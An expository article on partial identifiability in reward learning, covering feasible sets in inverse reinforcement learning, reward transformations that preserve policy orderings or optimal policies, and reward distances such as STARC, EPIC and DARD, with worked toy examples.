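# Partial identifiability of reward functions, and the ranking of behaviour that all consistent rewards share

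## Rewards, policies and why evidence leaves several rewards standing

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a reward to each step the agent takes, and the agent tries to make the sum as large as possible. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so researchers developed reward learning, in which a program infers one from what people do or from which of two results they prefer. More than one reward function usually fits such evidence, and collecting more evidence of the same kind often does not help. The theory of partial identifiability describes which reward functions fit the evidence, how they differ, and which conclusions about behaviour hold under all of them.

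### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule τ that gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows π produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, whose return is the discounted sum R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … One policy can produce many trajectories, because the starting state, the transitions and the policy's actions can all be random. The expected return J(π) is the probability-weighted average of their returns, and an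 optimal policy maximizes J(π).

To compute J it is enough to know how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. That list of discounted frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t).

R(s, a) denotes the reward averaged over possible next states. Expected return is then a dot product, J(π) = Σ η(s, a)R(s, a) = η · R. Much of the argument in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) relies on this identity. The policy affects J only through η and the reward only through R, and J is linear in each. The entries of η always sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

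A two-state world from the same paper gives a feel for what linearity does. Action 0 sends the agent to state 0 and action 1 sends it to state 1, wherever it stands. It starts in either state with probability ½, and γ = ½. If it always takes action 1, it does so in state 0 with discounted frequency ½ (only ever at the first step) and in state 1 with frequency ½ + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1½. Its expected return is therefore ½R(0, 1) + 1½R(1, 1), and the frequencies sum to 2, as they should. The other deterministic policies are "always 0", "stay" (remain in the present state) and "swap" (move to the other one). Working out their occupancy measures in the same way gives

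J(always 0) + J(always 1) = 1½ J(stay) + ½ J(swap)

for every reward function whatever. So no reward puts both "stay" and "swap" above both of the others. There are 12 strict rankings of the four policies with "always 0" below "always 1", and Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only six of them.

In the smallest useful MDP, a person chooses one of three outcomes, a, b or c, and the run ends. Formally, the process moves to a terminal state where the reward is always zero. The reward function is then three numbers, r = (r_a, r_b, r_c). A policy is a lottery p = (p_a, p_b, p_c) whose probabilities add to 1. Because the choice happens once, with no discount, the lottery is also the occupancy measure, ignoring the terminal state. Expected return is p · r. Under r = (4, 3, 0), choosing b for certain has an expected return of 3, and a coin flip between a and c has an expected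 return of 2.

### Evidence from behaviour and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for MDPs as finding the reward function an agent is maximising, given the environment and the agent's optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a psychologist trying to work out what motivates a mouse and a marketer trying to learn from people's behaviour on a website what an offer is worth to them.

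The observer needs an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour, called a behavioural model. The simplest is that the agent acts optimally. But people make mistakes, and two other common models, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, describe an agent that is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one.

A reward function can be learned from preference comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person picks the better of two trajectories, or of two fragments of trajectories, and the program looks for a reward function whose returns match the picks. This suits tasks that people can judge but cannot perform. The usual model assumes that people sometimes pick wrongly, more often when the two returns are close. In the three-outcome case, a demonstration is a choice among all three outcomes, while a comparison is a choice between two of them, such as b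 and c.

### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the given evidence and a given model of how that evidence arose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, use the term for the rewards that can explain the same observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) contrasts the feasible-set approach with the more familiar one of selecting the single reward function with the highest likelihood.

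Suppose the person takes a, and suppose the observer assumes that people maximise expected return. Then a for certain must do at least as well as every lottery:

r_a ≥ p_a r_a + p_b r_b + p_c r_c, for all p.

Putting all the probability on b gives r_a ≥ r_b, and putting it all on c gives r_a ≥ r_c. These two inequalities are also sufficient, because the right-hand side is a weighted average of r_a, r_b and r_c, so it cannot exceed r_a. The feasible set is therefore every r with r_a ≥ r_b and r_a ≥ r_c. It contains (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), which rank b and c in opposite ways, as well as (1, 0, 0), (−1, −7, −7) and (0, 0, 0). Some comparisons hold under every feasible r. For example, no lottery has a higher expected reward than getting a for certain. These shared comparisons make up the dominance order.

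Some of the observer's uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more observation removes it. Suppose the person is indifferent between a and b and picks each half the time. After one choice of a, the observer has the set just described. Sooner or later the person picks b, which adds r_b ≥ r_a, and the set shrinks to the rewards with r_a = r_b ≥ r_c. But no further observation can show how far r_c lies below the other two, because an optimal chooser avoids c whether they dislike it slightly or intensely. Partial identifiability refers to this second kind of uncertainty, in which the feasible set contains more than one reward even with unlimited data. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) makes the same point for any single task, where infinitely many reward functions yield exactly the observed policy.

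Even with unlimited data, what an observer can learn depends on whether they see the agent's whole policy or only its trajectories. Amin and Singh treat these cases separately. An observer who sees only trajectories learns nothing directly about what the agent would do in states it never enters, however many runs they watch.

Amin and Singh also divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Over four states, subtracting 1 from the reward (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1), and an agent with either reward would behave identically in every environment. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. They call the ambiguity between (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3) experimental, because it remains only as a result of the particular menu offered. One choice from a menu of b and c alone would distinguish the two rewards.

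### Rewards that explain anything

The two inequalities of the three-outcome case have a counterpart in every finite MDP, which Ng and Russell worked out for an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. In Amin and Singh's restatement, R is the vector of state rewards, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy π, and P_a holds those under action a. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

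(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every component.

The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state for an agent that follows π. Multiplying it by P_π gives the expected value of the next state under π, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value of the next state after action a. The condition is that, in every state, the first value is at least as large as the second. Each inequality is linear in R, so the feasible set is an intersection of half-spaces.

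The all-zero reward, R = 0, satisfies all of these inequalities with equality for any policy π, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell called the existence of a large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and treated it as the main difficulty of the problem. They proposed a heuristic that chooses the reward under which the observed policy beats suboptimal policies by the widest margin. Without a bound, this heuristic would increase the rewards indefinitely, and lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list a cap on their size among the fixes. In the three-outcome case, with each reward between 0 and 1, the heuristic returns (1, 0, 0) when the person takes a. This makes b and c equally good, although the person's choice gives no evidence that they are.

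Further experiments do not rule out the zero reward either, because it also satisfies the inequalities that each new environment adds. Amin and Singh argue that no method could reasonably promise to detect a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward may do anything, including exactly what an agent with some non-constant reward R would do, so a program that always recognised the constant reward would sometimes misidentify R. Their definition of successful identification therefore lets the program output anything when the true reward is constant.

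Excluding constant rewards does not solve the problem, because a construction in the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues gives, for any policy π, a reward under which π is optimal. In each state, it assigns reward 0 to every action that π takes with positive probability and −1 to every other action. Following π therefore gives a return of 0, the highest possible. If π is deterministic, any other policy takes a penalised action in some state, so π is the only policy that takes a best action in every state. For a person who always picks c, the construction gives (−1, −1, 0). For one who flips a coin between a and b, it gives (0, 0, −1), which makes the coin flip optimal but makes always picking a, or always picking b, just as good.

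If rewards can depend on the action, assuming that an agent is optimal in a single environment excludes no behaviour. The assumption can exclude behaviour once the observer restricts the rewards under consideration. Suppose the reward in the two-state world above depends only on the state. An optimal agent then goes to the better state and stays there, so "swap" is optimal only if the two states have the same reward. If the reward can also depend on the action, the construction makes "swap" the unique optimum. The same behaviour can therefore be explained by a constant reward alone or by many other rewards as well, depending on which rewards the observer considers.

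### When the data are enough

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward can be good enough for a designer who only wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator, as long as the reward helps with the imitation, but not for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about.

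*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) tests whether evidence about a reward is enough for a given purpose by treating both as functions of the reward. A data source f takes a reward function and returns the data that an agent or judge with that reward would produce in unlimited quantity, such as a policy or a ranking of trajectories. A use g takes a reward function and returns the answer that somebody needs from it, such as an optimal policy. Each function sorts all reward functions into groups, called its invariance partition, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group when the function returns the same thing for both.

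A program that fits the data perfectly may settle on any reward in the true reward's group under f. That does no harm if all members of the group give the same answer under g, and so the data suffice when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies f's groups never straddle g's, that is, g(R₁) = g(R₂),

for all R₁ and R₂. The partition belonging to f then refines the one belonging to g, meaning that each group of g is a union of whole groups of f. The authors write this f ≤ g.

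Applying the test to the three-outcome case requires a rule for ties. Since f must return a single object for each reward, let it return the full set of best outcomes, as if the person chose each of them with some positive probability. Under this stricter model, a person who only picks a must have r_a strictly above both r_b and r_c, and a person with the zero reward would sometimes pick each of the three outcomes. The zero reward is consistent with all behaviour only if agents may break ties however they like.

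| What the observer learns | Groups of rewards | Enough to pick a best outcome? | Enough to rank all lotteries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set of best outcomes | 7 | Yes | No |
| The full ranking of a, b and c, ties included | 13 | Yes | No |
| The ranking of all lotteries | Infinitely many | Yes | Yes |

The second row fails in the last column because the rewards (4, 3, 0) and (4, 1, 0) both rank a over b over c, but they rank b differently against a coin flip between a and c. The coin flip has expected return 2 under both rewards, while b has return 3 under the first and 1 under the second.

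Two general results follow from the definitions. First, if someone can compute g's answer from f's data alone, then f ≤ g. For example, the full ranking determines the set of best outcomes. So if an intermediate quantity is too coarse for a purpose, everything computed from it is too coarse as well. Second, Skalse and colleagues show that when neither of two sources of evidence refines the other, the two together always leave strictly less ambiguity than either alone. Suppose one observer learns which of three outcomes are best and another learns which are worst. The first cannot separate the rewards (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), and the second cannot separate (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0). Each observer alone can sort rewards into 7 groups. Together they know the full ranking, which sorts rewards into 13.

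Refinement is only a partial order and does not measure how much ambiguity a source leaves. Skalse and Abate measure this by the greatest distance between two rewards in the same group, which requires a sensible definition of distance between reward functions. The test also assumes that the data come from f. The 2023 paper acknowledges that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and that real data sets can be small.

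Both f and g depend on the environment as well as the reward. Knowing that a is the best outcome is enough to predict every later choice from the same menu. But if a is sold out, an agent with the reward (4, 3, 0) takes b and an agent with (4, 0, 3) takes c, and we can't tell from the earlier choices which of them the person resembles.

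## Changes to a reward that keep the ranking of all policies

An observer who knows how a person ranks all lotteries over a, b and c can predict every choice the person would make among those lotteries. In a general MDP, the counterpart is the policy order, the ranking of all policies by expected return. To tell whether evidence is enough to recover the policy order, we need to know which rewards share the same one. Two rewards have the same policy order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

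### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0. Doubling (4, 3, 0) gives (8, 6, 0), which doubles the expected return of every lottery and so does not change their ranking. A negative c would reverse the ranking, and c = 0 would give all lotteries the same expected return.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It starts from a potential, a function Φ that gives a number to each state. The reward of each step then gains the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves:

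R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Designers use it to give a learning agent hints. In a maze, for example, they can give higher potential to states closer to the exit, so that the agent earns reward for each step toward it.

In the two-state world, where the action picks the next state and γ = ½, a shaped reward can look very different from the original. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in state 1, even if it started there, and 0 otherwise. Let Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 4.

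| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The new reward lowers the expected return of every policy by exactly 2, so the ranking stays the same. The expected returns of "always 1", "stay", "swap" and "always 0" fall from 2, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, −1, −1 and −2. The new reward seems to describe an agent that dislikes being in state 1, since staying there gives −1 per step and staying in state 0 gives 0, but leaving state 1 gives −4.

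The reason is that the shaping terms telescope. Over the first n steps of a trajectory they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state between s₀ and sₙ is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every infinite trajectory by exactly −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so J(π) falls by the same amount for every policy, which is the average of Φ over the starting states. In the example this is the average of 0 and 4.

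Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state. The reward in terminal states has to stay at zero, so their potential must be zero as well. In the three-outcome case, this leaves only the potential of the starting state to choose, and setting it to −1 turns (4, 3, 0) into (5, 4, 1). If runs can differ in length, adding 1 to the reward at every step before the end is generally not shaping, because it favours longer runs.

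The third change, S′-redistribution, comes from Skalse and colleagues. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if they give every action in every state the same expected reward:

Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) for all s and a, where both sums are over s′.

Suppose outcome b is a raffle ticket that wins a quarter of the time. Choosing b has an expected reward of 3 if the reward is 3 whether the ticket wins or loses, 12 on a win and 0 on a loss, or 0 on a win and 4 on a loss. A policy controls only whether the person takes the ticket, so all three versions give every policy the same expected return. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward of a transition that never happens, such as arriving in state 0 after taking action 1 in the two-state world.

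Shaping changes the returns of all trajectories from the same starting state by the same amount, so it cannot change which of them is better. Redistribution can change how they rank. If a win is worth 12, a winning ticket beats outcome a, which is worth 4, but if the ticket is worth 3 whether it wins or loses, it never beats a. Someone who compares finished trajectories could therefore tell the versions apart, but someone who watches only choices could not. Redistribution also depends on the transition probabilities, so at other odds the three versions would give the ticket different values.

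Many authors write rewards as functions of state and action only, R(s, a). Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that combining shaping and redistribution can change such a reward by more than a constant and a scale factor. Either change alone would make the reward depend on s′, except shaping with a constant Φ, which only adds a constant. But shaping the reward with any Φ and then averaging over s′ gives R(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), which is again a function of state and action.

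### Why no other change works

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards have the same policy order exactly when some sequence of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. It holds for a fixed set of transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. In their longer treatment, they note that two rewards with the same policy order under one starting-state distribution have the same order under every other, as long as every state remains reachable.

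One direction of the theorem follows from how the three changes affect J. Scaling by c multiplies J by c, shaping subtracts a constant from J, and redistribution leaves J unchanged. Any combination therefore gives J₂ = cJ₁ + k with c > 0, which puts policies in the same order as J₁. The converse requires showing that if two rewards give the same policy order, their returns are related in this way, and that the three changes are then enough to turn one reward into the other.

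The argument starts from the shape of the set of occupancy measures. Each occupancy measure is a list of |S||A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The numbers are not free. The discounted visits to a state s′ must equal the probability μ₀(s′) of starting there plus the discounted flow into it:

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ₀(s′) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) η(s, a), where the second sum runs over all s and a.

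This is one equation for each state, which leaves at most |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Skalse and Abate obtain the same limit from potential shaping, and then show that the set has exactly this many dimensions. A policy that takes every action with positive probability has |A| − 1 free probabilities in each state. Changing any of them changes the occupancy measure, because π(a | s) is η(s, a) divided by the sum of η(s, ·). Invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, then implies that the occupancy measures of these policies form an open set, so each is surrounded by a small ball of dimension |S|(|A| − 1) that contains only occupancy measures.

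The whole set is convex and has finitely many corners. In the three-outcome case it is the triangle of lotteries, with a, b and c at the corners. In the two-state world it is a quadrilateral whose corners are the four deterministic policies. It is also two-dimensional, because its points have four coordinates that satisfy two equations. Any four points in a plane satisfy a linear relation, so a single equation relates the returns of these four policies under every reward.

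Now take two rewards with the same policy order. J₁ and J₂ are both linear on the set of occupancy measures. In two dimensions the policies that tie under J₁ lie on parallel lines, and in more dimensions on parallel planes or hyperplanes. Two policies tie under J₁ exactly when they tie under J₂, so within the small ball the two families of lines coincide. Linear functions with the same lines and the same uphill direction can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, which gives J₂ = cJ₁ + k. (If J₁ is constant then so is J₂, and the formula holds trivially.)

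This step needs the ball. The rewards (4, 3, 0) and (4, 1, 0) rank the three certain outcomes the same way, so telling them apart requires lotteries such as the coin flip between a and c.

The last step is to turn the relation between returns into changes of the reward. Scaling R₁ by c and then shaping it with a potential of −k on the starting states and 0 elsewhere gives a reward R₃ under which every policy has the same expected return as under R₂. These returns are determined by the |S||A| expected rewards R(s, a). Keeping η · R fixed for every occupancy measure η imposes |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 independent conditions on them, one more than the dimension of the set of occupancy measures, because that set does not pass through the origin. This leaves |S| − 1 directions in which the expected rewards can vary without changing any return. Shaping with potentials that average zero over the starting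 states supplies |S| − 1 such directions, so there are no others. Shaping R₃ with some potential of this kind therefore gives it the same expected rewards as R₂, and redistribution accounts for any remaining difference.

The same geometry means that two rewards with different policy orders always rank some pair of policies in opposite ways, unless one of the rewards makes all policies equal. If the two families of lines cross, some direction increases J₁ and decreases J₂, and the ball contains a pair of policies that differ in that direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved this result in their 2022 paper on reward hacking. A feasible set that contains two such rewards therefore always leaves some pair of policies incomparable, because each reward prefers a different one. This happens however similar the rewards are, though similarity makes the contradictory pairs rarer or the differences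 in return smaller.

### How many numbers matter

The proof also gives a count of how much of a reward function affects the policy order.

| Environment | Rewards R(s, a, s′) | Lost to redistribution | Lost to shaping | Left, including scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among three outcomes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-state world | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 states, 4 actions | 400 | 360 | 10 | 30 |
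| General case | \|S\|²\|A\| | \|S\|\|A\|(\|S\| − 1) | \|S\| | \|S\|(\|A\| − 1) |

With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 parameters, one for each transition. They affect policy returns only through the 40 expected rewards of the state-action pairs, so redistribution accounts for 360 parameters. Potential shaping accounts for 10 more, one for each state, because every nonzero potential changes at least one expected reward. A potential that changed none would satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S′)] for every state and action, which is impossible at the state where Φ is furthest from zero, since γ is below 1. Of the remaining 30 parameters, one is the scale, which does not affect the policy order, so 29 determine the order.

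The proportion of a reward function's parameters that affects the ranking of policies falls as the environment grows. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 4,000,000 parameters, of which 3,000 are left after redistribution and shaping. An observer doesn't need to recover the other 3,997,000 to rank the policies in that environment.

When there are only three outcomes, a, b and c, and a person prefers a to c, a single number describes the reward once its scale and zero point are ignored. This number is the position of b on the scale from c to a, (r_b − r_c)/(r_a − r_c). For rewards (r_a, r_b, r_c), it is ¾ for (4, 3, 0) and ¼ for (4, 1, 0).

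### Measuring how far two rewards disagree

The theorem determines whether two rewards give the same policy order. A reward learned from finite data will almost never match the true one exactly, so whoever uses it also needs to know how bad the mismatch is. The ordinary straight-line (L₂) distance between the two lists of numbers is a misleading measure of this. The rewards (4, 3, 0) and (40, 30, 0) are 45 apart but rank all lotteries identically, while (0.04, 0.03, 0) and (−0.04, −0.03, 0) are 0.1 apart but rank them in opposite orders.

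*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for standardised reward comparison, introduces a family of distances between reward functions. Each distance is computed in three steps, and differences that don't affect the ranking of policies are removed before anything is measured.

1. Canonicalise. Apply a linear function that maps all rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution to one representative among them.
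2. Normalise. Divide the representative by its size, so that scale drops out. If the representative is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Compare. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the three-outcome case, one way to canonicalise a reward is to subtract the average of its three values. Both (4, 3, 0) and (5, 4, 1) then become (5, 2, −7)/3. Dividing this vector by its length gives (5, 2, −7)/√78.

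For general MDPs, Skalse and colleagues propose a method called value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Fix any policy π, for example one that chooses actions at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward in question. Then compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where the average is over the next state S′. The result is the advantage of taking action a once and following π afterwards, compared with following π from the start. The averaging removes redistribution. Shaping cancels because a potential Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), which offsets the terms that shaping added to the reward.

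This holds for the two rewards in the two-state world. Under the original reward, a random policy has V = 1 in both states. Under the shaped reward, with entries 0, 3, −4 and −1, it has V(0) = 1 and V(1) = −3. Under both rewards, VAL gives ½ for action 1 and −½ for action 0 in either state.

In their standard version, Skalse and Abate canonicalise each reward by choosing the representative with the smallest L₂ length, then divide it by that length. The distance between two rewards is half the L₂ distance between the results, which is always between 0 and 1. In the three-outcome case, the smallest representative is the reward with its average subtracted. The table applies this version to the reward (4, 3, 0) and five others.

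| Compared with (4, 3, 0) | L₂ distance | STARC distance | Worst loss, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 0) | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 4, 1) | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.28 | 50% |
| (4, 0, 3) | 4.24 | 0.72 | 94% |
| (0, 1, 4) | 6.00 | 1 | 100% |

The last column shows how much true return can be lost when the true reward is R₁ = (4, 3, 0) and a program with the reward R₂ replaces one lottery with another that is at least as good under R₂. For example, with R₂ = (4, 0, 3), the program might start from a ¾ chance of a and a ¼ chance of b. This lottery has an expected return of 3 under R₂, the same as getting c for certain. Switching to c lowers the true return from 3.75 to 0, out of a possible range of 4. Yet by the L₂ distance, (4, 0, 3) is closer to the true reward than (8, 6, 0), which causes no such loss.

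Two bounds tie the STARC distance d to this loss, which reinforcement learning researchers call regret. Both divide the loss by the range of J₁, the gap between the best and the worst policy. The upper bound states that there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

So a small distance guarantees a small loss. The lower bound states that there is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

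J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

So when the distance is large, the worst loss is large too. The constants depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the rewards. In the table, the ratio of the worst loss to the distance is about 1.8 for (4, 1, 0), 1.3 for (4, 0, 3) and 1 for the reversed reward.

To prove the upper bound, suppose two standardised rewards differ by at most ε per step. Every policy's expected returns under the two rewards then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so replacing π₁ by a policy that is no worse under one reward lowers the expected return under the other by at most twice that amount. The proof of the lower bound uses the ball of occupancy measures again. Some pairs of policies at opposite ends of a diameter of this ball have the same expected return under R₂. The larger the angle between the two rewards, the more the expected returns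 of some such pair differ under R₁.

Skalse and colleagues also show that any two distances with both properties stay within constant factors of each other, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve much on STARC. That conclusion depends on their definition of regret, which they call fairly strong. It counts every pair of policies, including pairs that no competent optimiser would choose between. A program that fully optimises (4, 1, 0) picks a, which is also the best outcome under (4, 3, 0), so it loses nothing. The 50% in the table comes from replacing b with a ¼ chance of a and a ¾ chance of c, which is just as good under (4, 1, 0). The STARC distance can therefore be too pessimistic for somebody who plans to fully optimise the learned reward. It suits somebody who will optimise only partway or who wants to compare arbitrary policies.

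### Earlier distances

STARC replaced two earlier proposals. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. EPIC canonicalises only shaping. It replaces R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user picks. It then takes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards over random transitions. The calculation makes no use of the transition probabilities. That was deliberate, since a reward may have to serve in several environments, and Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on the regret of optimal policies.

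Because EPIC leaves out the transition probabilities, it gives weight to transitions that never occur. In the two-state world, suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for taking action 1 in state 0 and arriving in state 0, which is impossible. One also gives 1 for each actual step into state 1, and the other gives −1. The rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance is close to zero because the large shared entry dominates the correlation. Skalse and colleagues prove that constructions of this kind exist in every environment. EPIC does satisfy an upper bound, but the bound measures the loss relative to the overall size of R₁, which can be enormous while the gap between the best and worst policy is tiny.

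The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be positive when they rank all policies alike in every environment. For example, two rewards might be zero except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. The first is then 1 if the agent returns to s₁ and ½ if it moves to s₂, and the second has these values swapped. Whatever the transition probabilities, each gives a fixed positive expected reward for taking a₁ in s₁, and only the size of that reward can differ, so the two rank all policies alike. Their EPIC distance is positive because no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other.

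In 2022 Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, the dynamics-aware reward distance, which uses the transition probabilities in the canonicalisation. They gave no regret bound for it. Skalse and colleagues found that impossible transitions can still affect the distance. Their counterexample has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive.

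To test how much these defects matter in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. They combined different methods for each of the three steps into 223 distances and measured how well each one correlated with regret. With the L₂ distance in the last two steps, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. With L₁, the sum of absolute differences, the VAL correlation rose to 0.873. VAL gave a higher correlation than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of the other two steps, though the improvement was moderate. Part of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation may come from the test, which measured regret only between optimal policies, while the STARC bounds cover all pairs of policies.

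Unlike EPIC, a STARC distance is specific to one environment. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action, and a user interested in a different environment can collect the samples there. This works if the user can access that environment before relying on the reward.

Estimating the distance from samples adds noise. In a second experiment they used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must reach a target, where states and actions are continuous and the theorems do not strictly apply. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. This order is as expected, but the true distance of the shaped copy is 0. They suspect that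 noise always increases the estimate, because the estimate adds up absolute values. At that level of noise, the estimates can help to choose the best of several learned rewards, but they cannot confirm that any of them gives the right policy order.

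## Changes to a reward that keep only the optimal policies

Somebody who plans to fully optimise a learned reward needs it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, but not the same order over all policies. Many more rewards meet this condition than preserve the full policy order. Scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve the optimal policies, and so do changes that reorder only suboptimal policies. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot rule out such changes.

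### Choosing a new value function

The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V\*(s) = maxₐ (R(s, a) + γE[V\*(S′)]),

and no other function does. An action is optimal in s if it attains the maximum. Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal if it takes only such actions in every state, including states it never visits.

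Their optimality-preserving transformations replace V\* with a function of one's own choosing. To turn R₁ into R₂:

1. Find the optimal actions in each state under R₁.
2. Choose any function ψ of the state, with ψ = 0 in terminal states.
3. Give each optimal action the expected reward ψ(s) − γE[ψ(S′)].
4. Give every other action any expected reward below that amount.

An optimality-preserving transformation turns R₁ into R₂ if some function ψ of the state satisfies R₂(s, a) + γE[ψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Then ψ satisfies the Bellman equation for R₂, so it is the optimal value function of R₂, and R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁. Conversely, if R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁, its optimal value function satisfies the condition on ψ. Two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation turns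 one into the other.

With three outcomes, there is one value to choose, ψ. If the original rewards for a, b and c are (4, 3, 0), the new reward must give a exactly ψ and give b and c less. Setting ψ = 4 allows (4, 0, 3), and ψ = −1 allows (−1, −7, −2). In both, a is still best, but c now ranks above b.

In the two-state world, the conditions on the new reward also include the discounted value of ψ at the next state. A reward of 1 for each step that ends in state 1 makes action 1 optimal everywhere. To keep the same optimal policies with ψ(0) = 4 and ψ(1) = 0, the new reward must give action 1 a value of 4 − ½ · 0 = 4 in state 0 and 0 − ½ · 0 = 0 in state 1. It must give action 0 less than 4 − ½ · 4 = 2 in state 0 and less than 0 − ½ · 4 = −2 in state 1. For example, it could give action 0 a value of 1 in state 0 and −6 in state 1.

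| Policy | Original expected return | New expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 |
| Swap | 1 | −2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | −1½ |

"Always 1" is still the best policy, but "always 0" and "swap" have changed places. To see which changes of this kind are possible, define the shortfall of an action as the amount by which it misses the best value:

δ(s, a) = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(S′)] − R(s, a).

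When we add up rewards along a trajectory, the terms in ψ telescope to ψ(s₀), just as shaping potentials do, which gives

J(π) = E[ψ(S₀)] − Σ η(s, a)δ(s, a).

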